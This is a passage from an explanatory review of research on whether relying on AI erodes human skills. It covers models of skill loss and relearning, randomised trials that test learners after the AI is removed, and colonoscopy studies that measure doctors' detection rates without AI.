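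Both thresholds of return therefore depend on how fast people relearn. The population with a threshold of 0.49 relearns twice as fast as the one with a threshold of 0.32. The speed at which skills erode does not affect these thresholds, because people who have used AI for long enough have no skill left either way, but it does affect how easily a population becomes dependent. When b is 0.6 and skills have had time to adjust to how people work, the tipping point is at 71 per cent of people using AI if erosion is slow, and at 48 per cent if it is four times as fast.

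A temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, can be enough to keep people using AI after it ends. Lambiotte simulated 10,000 people who mostly worked alone with b at 0.6, raised b to 1.2 for a while, and then returned it to 0.6. People occasionally chose a way of working at random, so there was always someone to copy. Assuming people reconsider about once a week, a fifteen-week advantage had no lasting effect. After a sixteen-week advantage, 30 per cent of the simulated populations stayed with AI, and after seventeen weeks all of them did.

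It also matters who has the skill. Two populations with 70 per cent of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6 could end up in opposite states. The population returned to working without AI if a large share of those already doing so were skilled, whereas everyone ended up using AI if AI users held most of the skill. Skill held by someone working without AI contributed about three times as much to a return to unaided work as the same skill held by an AI user, whose skill was fading. A company with eight practised reviewers among its forty would do well to have those eight do their reviews without AI.

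However, the people in this model only compare present earnings. They never ask what they would earn after relearning. A reviewer who did ask would go back much sooner. If she has lost all her skill, relearns at rate λ and discounts the future at rate δ, returning for good pays her whenever

b < λ/(λ + δ)

At Lambiotte's slower relearning rate, skill adapts over about five weeks if people reconsider weekly. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the right-hand side is 0.99, so she should return almost as soon as AI becomes worse than expert work. If she relearns at the 0.3 a year of Caosun and Aral's example, the right-hand side is 0.75. So when relearning takes weeks, people in this model stay locked in mainly because nobody plans ahead or can afford a few weeks of poor work, and an employer could solve that by paying reviewers while they practise. When relearning takes years, even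 someone who plans well may have good reason to stay with the AI.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in a similar population. In its main example, adoption jumps when AI's benefit reaches about 0.925 and reverses only when the benefit falls to about 0.325. The model also includes *crowding*, the loss in value of AI-assisted work as more people use the same tools and produce similar results. Two stable states exist only if skill erosion outweighs crowding. Crowding might protect illustrators or novelists, whose customers pay for originality, but it hardly helps contract reviewers, because a company wants its faulty clauses found even if other companies' reviewers all find the same ones.

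### Reliability and capability

An AI can improve by doing better work when it functions or by failing less often. The models so far combine the two, but *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) separates the quality of the AI's work (*capability*) from the chance that it functions at all (*reliability*). When the AI fails, the worker has to do the task alone. Her employer decides how much of the work to pass through her. Passing more through her lowers output today because the AI is better than she is, but it can preserve or build her skill.

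In their model, a worker learns by taking part in cases that the AI handles and by practising when it fails. To keep her skill from falling, the employer has to involve her in at least this share of the work:

E/(Lπ + E)

Here π is the chance that the AI fails, L is how fast she learns, and E is how fast her skill erodes. In one of their examples, L is 0.5 and E is 0.3. She then needs to be involved in at least 57 per cent of the work if the AI fails 45 per cent of the time, 86 per cent if it fails 10 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent if it fails 1 per cent of the time. Bainbridge had already described in 1983 the irony that a more reliable machine gives people less practice for the moment it fails.

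An employer whose workers can't leave maintains their skill only as insurance against AI failures. As the AI becomes more reliable, this insurance is worth less, so the employer steadily invests less in skill. A more capable AI doesn't change that investment, because the worker's skill matters later only when the AI is down. The employer invests most in the least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn and their wages rise least when they learn it.

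When two firms pay the same wages and workers can move between them, firms can also attract workers by developing their skills. Investment in skill may then shift towards the most skilled workers who are still below the AI's level, because more skill raises their future wages most. In this case, a more capable AI increases investment, because the model assumes that workers learn more from an AI that is further ahead of them.

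Greater AI reliability can raise or lower investment. In Singh and colleagues' example, investment peaks when the AI fails about half the time. If the AI almost never fails, workers get little practice alone, so involving them builds little skill. If it fails constantly, they have little good AI work to learn from, and involving them reduces an already thin margin. The peak depends on workers being able to move and on their learning from both practice alone and good AI work. It weakened or disappeared when Singh and colleagues let workers learn from only one.

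Few companies would buy an AI that fails half the time, so the tools they do buy fall on the side of the peak where greater reliability reduces investment in people, much as it does for the single employer. The model also covers only failures that everyone knows about, such as outages, and not errors like confidently passing a bad indemnity clause. An employer who stopped investing in skill because outages had become rare would also lose the people who could catch such errors.

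### How long it takes to rebuild expertise

Caosun and Aral's skill equation implies how long a worker would need to recover after giving up AI. The time for her skill to rise from S₀ to S₁, as shares of full skill, is

(1/κ) ln[(1 − S₀)/(1 − S₁)]

With κ at 0.3 a year, the worker who chose her own AI use would need about three years to get from 0.875 to 0.95. The worker whose manager chose would need five and a half years to reach 0.95, and someone starting from nothing would need ten. The first two estimates are probably too long, because people often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and the equation does not account for this. The estimate for a novice is less affected.

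A company also needs novices to train, and work for them to train on. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model from one worker to a company with junior and senior staff. AI covers a growing share of the company's tasks, starting with the routine ones that juniors used to learn from. Juniors become seniors only by practising, without help, on tasks that the AI doesn't cover, which become fewer each year. In the main version of the model, the junior share of the staff rises from 58 to 66 per cent by 2035, while fewer juniors become seniors.

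The company loses no output until 2032, when it first has fewer seniors than it needs. The loss reaches 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 9 per cent by 2050. Long before the loss is large, the company has lost much of its capacity for work that the AI can't do, and with it the ability to rebuild its expertise when the work changes. In contract review, the work might change because a new law makes old clauses risky.

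If a novice takes ten years to become an expert, as in the calculation above, a company that waited until the 2032 shortage to start training people would have no new experts of its own until 2042. It could hire experts from elsewhere in the meantime, unless its competitors had also waited.

The dates are much less reliable than the order of events. Catrinescu fits the productivity gains to experiments from 2023 to 2025 but assumes the speed of adoption, and describes the rate at which AI absorbs experts' judgement as the least certain number in the model. The result also depends on the assumption that expertise comes only from unassisted practice. If juniors could learn much of the trade by working with AI, the shortage would come later or not at all.

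### If working with AI also teaches

Many people learn something from an AI's work. Caosun and Aral's equations leave this out, but a small change can add it. Suppose a task done with AI teaches the worker a fraction *f* of what she would have learned by doing it alone. Her skill then moves towards S̄[1 − (1 − f)u] instead of S̄(1 − u). The results below, which are not from their paper, use the same settings as before and let the worker choose her AI use again.

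| What AI-assisted work teaches, compared with working alone (f) | Share of work done with AI | Skill in the long run | Output in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (0) | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.984 |
| A fifth as much (0.2) | 0.200 | 0.840 | 1.000 |
| Half as much (0.5) | 0.313 | 0.844 | 1.059 |
| Four fifths as much (0.8) | 0.425 | 0.915 | 1.159 |
| The same (1) | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.250 |
| A fifth more (1.2) | 0.575 | 1.115 | 1.359 |

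Steady-state loss disappears once AI-assisted work teaches more than a fifth as much as working alone. Skill loss persists longer, because the worker's skill stays below its level without AI unless assisted work teaches her at least as much as working alone. An AI that teaches a little can even leave her less skilled than one that teaches nothing, because she loses less skill each time she uses it and so uses it more. Developmental dependence appears only in the last row.

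Huang and Vishnoi report that their two outcomes, and the tipping point between them, persist when people also learn from tasks they delegate. In their general equations, the skill of someone who delegates everything drifts towards a default level, which need not be zero. As long as that level is below the AI's, the AI still outperforms her and she keeps delegating, but she may lose only a little skill. If working with the AI made her better than the AI, she would start doing some tasks herself again, and the low-skill outcome would disappear.

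Frigerio and colleagues' model can represent teaching as a floor below which an AI user's skill never falls. In the simplest version, with crowding at 0.25 and no random switching, both states are stable whenever AI's benefit is between 0.25 plus the floor and 1. That range runs from 0.25 to 1 with a floor of zero, shrinks to between 0.75 and 1 if AI users keep half of full skill, and vanishes if they keep three quarters. An AI that keeps its users at half of full skill could therefore make dependence much easier to reverse, even if it never makes anyone an expert.

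Singh and colleagues' model includes learning from AI-assisted cases, so their finding about the single employer already accounts for it. But workers in the model learn only if the employer keeps them involved, and a very reliable AI leaves the employer little reason to do so.

### Skill as one number, and numbers nobody has measured

A real reviewer has many skills, and she may forget how to draft a routine notice but still spot a missing liability cap at a glance. When Huang and Vishnoi modeled a person with several skills that grow and fade separately, they still found two stable outcomes for each skill. The reviewer could therefore end up expert at some tasks and dependent on AI for others, which might be what she wants.

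Models that treat skills as separate leave out how one skill supports another, which may be an important omission. In Huang and Vishnoi's main model and in Lambiotte's, an AI user's results don't depend on her own skill at all. But a reviewer who reads well catches some of the AI's errors, so her results with the AI should get worse as her skill declines. Caosun and Aral's model allows for this when β is above 1, and the effect limits skill loss. A worker who loses skill then gains less from the AI, uses it less, and recovers some of her skill, and people who start at different skill levels end up at the same one.

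Worse results lead her to use the AI less only if she notices them. The reviewer whose quarterly checks kept finding three errors had no reason to use it less, even though both she and the AI were getting worse. None of these models includes a person who misjudges her results because she has lost the skill to judge them, although Huang and Vishnoi report that their pattern holds under some misperception of how well the AI performs.

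The larger weakness is that the models mostly use numbers chosen for illustration. Huang and Vishnoi describe their model as qualitative, and Lambiotte says he did not calibrate his against data. The papers cite trials and workplace studies in which people did worse once an AI was gone, but those studies measured the drop at one moment, while the models need rates of learning and forgetting over years.

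The results depend heavily on the assumed rate of skill loss. In Caosun and Aral's example, someone who stopped practising would lose half her skill in about two years and four months, compared with about three and a half weeks under Lambiotte's illustrative timing. Putting that faster rate into Caosun and Aral's equations narrows the range of α that produces steady-state loss from 0.75–1.25 to 0.99–1.01. A worker who knew her skill would fade within weeks would rarely use an AI whose benefits didn't outweigh the loss, so a freely chosen loss would almost never happen.

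A faster rate also makes it easier to give up AI, because in both papers' examples skill comes back as fast as it fades. In real work the two rates may differ greatly, so an employer needs to know both. If her reviewers forget in months but relearn in days, she can let them rely on the AI and plan for a bad week when it fails, but if relearning takes years, she should worry well before anyone's results decline.

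## Randomised trials that test people after the AI is removed

Experiments can show whether relying on AI leaves people less skilled, at least over short periods. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign some people to practise with an AI and others to practise without one, then give everyone the same test without AI. Since chance decides who gets the AI, the other group's scores show roughly how the AI users would have scored if they had practised without it.

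### Worse results soon after the AI has gone

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school pupils learning mathematics. It took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some classes practised with a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT. Others used a tutor that was built on the same model, GPT-4, but gave hints without directly giving the answer, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The rest practised without AI. Minutes after practising, all the pupils took an exam on matching problems without AI.

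Practice marks were 48 per cent higher with the chatbot than without AI, and 127 per cent higher with the tutor. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had practised without AI, and the tutor group did about as well as those pupils.

These percentages sound large partly because the marks were low. The effects that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues give for the same data imply that pupils without AI averaged about 28 out of 100 in practice and 32 on the exam. The chatbot raised practice marks to about 42 and the tutor to about 65. The 17 per cent loss on the exam was about five marks.

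The five-mark loss may not be real. Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes rather than single pupils, and a good teacher or a noisy room affects everyone in a class. Their 2,848 records, each of one pupil in one session, therefore contain much less information than 2,848 independent records would. The records came from 44 classes, only 13 of which had the chatbot.

The original analysis allowed for this, but used a method that can understate the uncertainty when there are few classes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues applied two methods designed for small numbers of classes. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the chatbot made no difference, rose from about 0.02 to 0.11 with one method and 0.10 with the other. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 12.4 marks to a gain of 1.5.

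The estimate also depends on how the analysis adjusts for teachers. The published analysis in effect compares classes that share a teacher, but six of the 13 chatbot classes had teachers who taught no class in another group. Without that adjustment, the loss shrinks to two marks and could easily be due to chance. Most of the confidence interval still corresponds to a loss, so the trial gives some reason to suspect harm but does not establish it.

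The result for the tutor is firmer. The tutor raised practice marks by 36 points, but the exam marks of pupils who had used it were within half a point of those of pupils without AI (interval −4.2 to +3.3). A teacher judging the tutor by practice marks would have expected a large gain in learning that did not appear on the exam. Pupils could make the same mistake. According to Knowledge at Wharton, those who had used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

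*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. Two used fraction problems and one used reading comprehension questions. People in the AI groups practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the AI already had each problem and its solution, so someone could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about ten minutes the sidebar disappeared, and everyone did three more problems without AI. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

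| Experiment | People analysed | Correct after AI | Correct without AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, no pretest | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but anyone with the AI could pass by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group.

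In the larger fraction experiment, the researchers screened people with three easy problems before anyone had AI and excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap in correct answers shrank to six points (p = 0.019), and the difference in skipping could be due to chance (p = 0.24). The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes them solve fewer problems, although people who had used AI also skipped more in the reading experiment.

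Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. A simpler explanation for much of the loss is missed practice. People who copied answers did not warm up during those ten minutes, though they are unlikely to have forgotten fractions in that time.

Two details of the fraction experiments made this difference larger. Anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution, so people working alone, who made more mistakes, saw more solutions. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared in practice a few minutes earlier. People without AI had worked on it then, while someone who had copied the answer might hardly have read it.

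Missed practice matters more when the skill is new. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as possible. Half had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that would write all the code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

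The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01). Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be chance, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

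The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them without help. Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more. Finding errors is also the skill a programmer needs to check what an AI has written.

### Answers, hints and explanations

After the fraction experiment that included a pretest, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. The 61 per cent who had mainly asked for answers got 65 per cent of the test problems right. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification got 76 per cent right, almost the same as the 77 per cent in the group without AI. The remaining 12 per cent, who said they had not used the AI at all, got 89 per cent right.

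People chose how to use the AI, and their choices may reflect how able or motivated they already were, so these results don't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe. People who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than those who never had it. Both groups worked alone, so the AI is unlikely to explain the difference. People's scores before the practice were similar, but they were based on three easy problems, which are a poor measure of ability.

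Random assignment allows a fairer estimate of the effect of using the AI. The group without AI should also contain about 12 per cent of people who would have ignored it. If they too would score 89, the average for everyone else in that group is

(77 − 0.12 × 89)/0.88 ≈ 75

People who used the AI averaged about 68. If having the AI without using it has no effect, using it lowered scores by about seven points. This calculation is not in the paper. It can't show how much of that loss came from asking for answers and how much from asking for hints, because nobody knows which people in the group without AI would have asked for which.

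Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and identified six ways in which the programmers used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
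| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people who sought explanations averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33 per cent. The slowest people also learned the least, so time spent on a task is a poor guide to how much someone is learning. The four people who had the AI check and fix their code took 31 minutes on average, but they spent that time getting the code to work rather than finding out why it had failed.

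These groups are very small, and the programmers chose how they used AI. A curious programmer may ask more questions and would perhaps have learned more without AI too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) has a table of studies that records whether researchers assigned the way people used AI or only observed it. The table lists Shen and Tamkin's study as a randomised trial but its patterns of use as observed.

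The same paper describes an unrandomised pilot study in which students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the study could not show that AI caused the gap.

Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the kind of help each class received. Classes that had practised with the hint-giving tutor scored five marks higher on the exam than classes with the plain chatbot. The difference is statistically significant in the conventional analysis (p = 0.04), but not with methods for small numbers of classes (p = 0.14 or 0.13). The comparison favours hints over answers, but the evidence for hints still comes largely from how people chose to use AI and from older research about teaching.

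### Weeks and months later

Results can reverse within a week, as they did in the experiment on calculating volumes. A loss measured immediately after people use AI might disappear by the next day, or it might grow as they forget what they only half learned.

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui waited much longer before testing people. He randomly assigned 120 undergraduates who were learning about AI to study with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the other group averaged 6.85, according to ScienceAlert's *Study finds ChatGPT may help you learn faster but there's a catch*.

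The ChatGPT users' average was about a sixth lower, and a gap that size is harder to dismiss after six weeks than it would be after a few minutes. But Barcaui tested how much knowledge students had retained, not whether they could do a job unaided. A late test alone also can't show whether the ChatGPT users learned less at the start or forgot faster. This matters to an employer because people who learned less need better training, while people who forget faster need more frequent practice.

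Researchers can separate the two by testing the same people several times, as Corbett and Tangen did. They recruited 375 people who strongly believed something false about psychology and randomly assigned them to talk with an AI that tried to correct the belief, read a textbook-style passage, or talk with an AI about something neutral. Everyone rated how strongly they held the belief, from 0 to 100, immediately afterwards, after ten days and after two months.

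Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data. The table shows how much lower belief was after the corrective conversation than after each of the other activities.

| Compared with | Immediately | After 10 days | After 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral AI conversation | 36.6 | 29.6 | 20.8 |
| Textbook-style passage | 9.8 | 12.9 | 8.2 |

After two months, the advantage over the neutral conversation had shrunk by nearly 16 points. The people whom the AI had corrected moved back towards their false belief by only six points, so forgetting can explain less than half of the change. The other ten points came from the neutral group, whose belief weakened although nobody had corrected it. Some of that weakening may be a statistical effect, because Corbett and Tangen had picked each person's strongest false belief, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time. People from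 the neutral group were also the least likely to return after two months.

The AI's advantage over reading is less certain. The two-month difference is statistically significant under some methods but not others, with p-values from 0.025 to 0.08. The reading passages also explained the topic without naming the false belief, so a text that rebutted the belief directly might have worked as well as the AI. Giving up a false belief is different from acquiring a skill such as contract review, but most of the benefit lasted for two months after the conversation ended.

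Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Lira and colleagues that people wrote better without AI after practising with it. Writers might learn from seeing a better version of their own paragraph, as the algebra pupils learned from worked solutions. In an experiment cited by Shen and Tamkin, however, AI improved people's emails, social media posts and performance reviews, but not the work they did alone afterwards. Shen and Tamkin also cite Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training. The consultants could do data science with AI but did not keep the ability after it was removed.

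*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared mathematics help written by ChatGPT with help written by human tutors and with no help, in a study of 274 people. Learning gains were 17 per cent with ChatGPT's help and 1.85 per cent with no help. ChatGPT's hints also led to larger gains than the human tutors' hints, but that difference could be due to chance. The word "equivalent" in the title is too strong, because failing to find a difference does not prove there is none.

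### Learning the AI's mistakes

In an experiment by Vicente and colleagues with 86 medical students, those who had trained with an AI kept making its consistent error when they later worked alone. The students diagnosed simulated cases that differed in their ratio of dark to light cells. Those who had trained with the AI also made the error on cases it had never judged. On new cases with equal numbers of dark and light cells, they chose the diagnosis that fitted the AI's error 76 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the other students. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues suggest that they may have learned to draw the line between the two diagnoses in the wrong place, which would explain why they did well on clear cases and badly on those near the line. The published significance tests overstate the certainty of the results because they treated each answer as independent, although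 every student gave many.

A contract reviewer could learn a mistake in the same way. Suppose her AI regularly approves renewal clauses that give a tenant too little notice. If she has learned from it what an acceptable clause looks like, she may keep approving similar clauses when the AI is unavailable. Practising without the AI would not correct this unless somebody told her which clauses she had misjudged.

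Cabitza and Vicente tested this kind of feedback on 289 medical students, again with simulated diagnoses. Some students received only the AI's advice, some also saw how confident it was, and some learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. They later judged 70 cases without the AI. In 30 of these, the diagnosis depended on a sign that nobody had told them about. The feedback group got 56 per cent of those 30 right, compared with 48 per cent for the group that received only advice and 46 per cent for the group that also saw the AI's confidence.

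The correct answer in all 30 cases was "positive", so a student who had simply become readier to say "positive" would have scored higher without learning the hidden sign. The feedback group did worse on the other 40 cases, with 74 per cent correct compared with 78 and 80 per cent for the other two groups, and over all 70 cases the three groups scored almost the same. Feedback changed how the students judged the cases, but it may not have improved their judgement. Cabitza and Vicente also assigned students by month of birth instead of at random, so the comparison is fair only if birth month is unrelated to diagnostic skill.

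### What separates the gains from the losses

The trials differ in what the AI provided and in what the other group had instead.

| Trial | What the AI provided | What the other group had | Delay before the test | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot | Answers on request | Practice without AI | Minutes | Lower, possibly by chance |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Hints | Practice without AI | Minutes | No difference found |
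| Liu and colleagues | Answers or hints on request | The same problems without AI | None | Lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | Code or explanations on request | The same tasks without AI | None | Lower |
| Barcaui | ChatGPT as a study aid | Traditional study | 45 days | Lower |
| Corbett and Tangen | Personal correction of a false belief | Neutral AI conversation or a passage to read | Up to two months | Better, though less certainly than reading |
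| Vicente and colleagues | Advice with one consistent error | Training without AI | After the training | Much worse on cases with that error |

In the fraction and programming trials, the AI could do the work that the test later required. In the fraction trial, a person could finish every practice problem without adding two fractions. Corbett and Tangen's AI could not replace people's effort like this, because people have to correct their own false beliefs. Unlike the neutral conversation, it gave them a reason to change their minds.

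The results also depend on what help the comparison group had. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, people without AI had problems they could solve and saw solutions after mistakes, so they were already learning well and the AI had little to add. The mathematics study with ChatGPT's written help compared it with no help. A learner who is stuck and gets no explanation may learn very little, so even ordinary hints would seem effective by comparison. Whether an AI develops someone's skill therefore depends partly on whether they would otherwise have had a good teacher, a textbook or nobody to ask.

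Advice about using AI often includes trying the problem first. Research on scaffolding supports this advice, and so does the success of the programmers who fixed their own errors. But neither Liu and colleagues nor Shen and Tamkin randomly required some AI users to try before asking for help, so their trials cannot show how much difference trying first would make. The puzzle study by Wu and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving some people a larger points penalty for each hint, which gave them a reason to think for longer before asking. They improved somewhat more than people with the smaller penalty, but the difference may be due to chance.

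An early attempt also makes feedback more useful. Everyone in the fraction experiments could see the correct solution after a mistake, but people who copied a correct answer made no mistake to be corrected. If the contract reviewer marks the clauses she thinks are faulty before opening the AI's list, she can learn something about her own reading from each difference. She would learn mainly about the AI from a later correction if she had opened its list first.

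Expecting to work alone might also change how people use an AI. Barcaui's students did not know a test was coming, so they had no reason to revise. Liu and colleagues told people that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, though not when they would lose access, and scores still fell. But these participants had little reason to learn instead of taking ChatGPT's answers, because their pay did not depend on their scores and they would probably never need to solve those fraction problems again.

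Shen and Tamkin's programmers also received a flat fee and had instructions to hurry. Their result may apply less to professionals, who care about their skills and will need them next month, although a reviewer with twenty contracts a day is under much the same pressure. The trials' results may apply more to hurried workplaces than to people who use an AI to learn.

### From an hour of practice to a career

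More than half of Shen and Tamkin's participants had been coding for at least seven years. The participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, although some of these groups were very small. General experience therefore doesn't seem to have protected people from learning less about an unfamiliar library when they used AI. Similarly, if a new law introduces a kind of clause that an experienced contract reviewer has never seen, and AI handles those clauses from the first day, she may never learn to judge them herself.

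That would be never-skilling in an expert. The trial does not show deskilling, because nobody tested whether the programmers had become worse at anything they could already do. Most of Liu and colleagues' participants could already do fractions, but ten minutes is too short for a skill to fade. The participants' seven-point loss also cannot be multiplied by the number of days in a working year. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the effect would build up if people keep missing practice, level off, or shrink as people learn when to ask for hints instead of answers.

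The trials also don't measure how quickly people recover. Three test problems are enough to detect a drop in performance, but not to show whether it would have disappeared by the tenth problem. A programmer who failed the Trio quiz might have caught up after an afternoon with the manual. To estimate relearning time, researchers would have to keep testing both groups while they practised without AI, until their scores met or stopped improving. The mathematical models depend on these relearning rates, which modellers currently have to assume.

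The AI systems have also changed since these trials. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4 and Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, both through a chat window where people had to ask for what they wanted. Shen and Tamkin expect people to lose more knowledge when they use coding agents, which do much more of the work, because users no longer have to think through each question. This prediction is reasonable, but their trial did not test it. Better systems may also explain more clearly and make fewer errors for trainees to copy, which would help people who use them to learn.

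A trial that followed experts for years would have to keep some of them away from AI all that time. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, in a session of about an hour. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25 per cent, and the researchers eventually switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. If people in the comparison group secretly use AI, both groups lose practice, and the trial will underestimate any harm. Over several years, with deadlines to meet and colleagues using AI, many more people would probably break the rule.

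## Evidence from workplaces that already use AI

Researchers can hardly keep half a profession away from AI for years, but in many workplaces, people who normally use AI have had to work without it temporarily. Some clinics switch it off on certain days, software fails, and one government banned a chatbot for a month. How well people work at these times is evidence of how months of ordinary use have affected them. This evidence is harder to interpret than a trial's, because other things also change over those months.

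### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one. AI systems now analyze the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors performed without AI after they had started using it. Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial in which it was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from about three months before the AI arrived. They left out the first 100 procedures at each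 centre after its arrival, while doctors were getting used to it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The detection rate therefore fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of detection, meaning the number of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma divided by the number in which they didn't, were 31 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.69).

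The comparison includes no clinics that went without AI over the same months. If the rate at such clinics had dropped from 28 to 25 per cent between autumn and winter, half of the Polish fall would have a cause other than AI.

The mix of patients may have changed after Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, because the centres gave the free places to people on their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors find adenomas in 15 per cent of procedures on people under 60, against 36 per cent for older people. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. Adjusting for both differences hardly changed the result, but the adjustment for age only separated people under 60 from everyone else. The researchers also didn't know the reason for referral for more than a third of the patients.

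Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points to workload as a possible cause, since tired or hurried doctors may miss more. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. But these figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies, and part of the rise filled the gap left by the screening programme, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less.

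On days when the AI was on, the doctors' detection rate was 25.3 per cent, which is also puzzling because it was lower than before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points. If the Polish patients had stayed the same, a similar gain might have brought the doctors to 36 per cent. Either this AI helped them very little, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would also explain some of the fall on days without AI. Budzyń and colleagues prefer to explain the gap by suggesting that the earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit, because AI had already made the doctors in those trials worse at working without it, lowering the comparison groups' results.

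The fall was also very uneven. The rates below come from the study's counts for each centre.

| Centre | Before AI | Without AI, after its introduction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues accept that the large falls at centres 1 and 3 could have followed from an unusually good autumn, since a centre that has had one will probably do worse in winter whatever happens. This can't easily explain the overall fall, though, because the two weaker centres should then have improved. A few doctors also account for much of the overall fall. The five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the fourteen men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which is small enough to be chance. With so few doctors, this is poor evidence of a difference between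 women and men.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when they worked without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports a similar doubt from Osmani, who says three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill and that they may simply behave differently when the AI is off. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the AI to draw a box could recover by deciding to look harder, but one who no longer recognises a flat, pale adenoma would need to relearn how.

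### Attempts to find the same effect

A later Norwegian trial did not find deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

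| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

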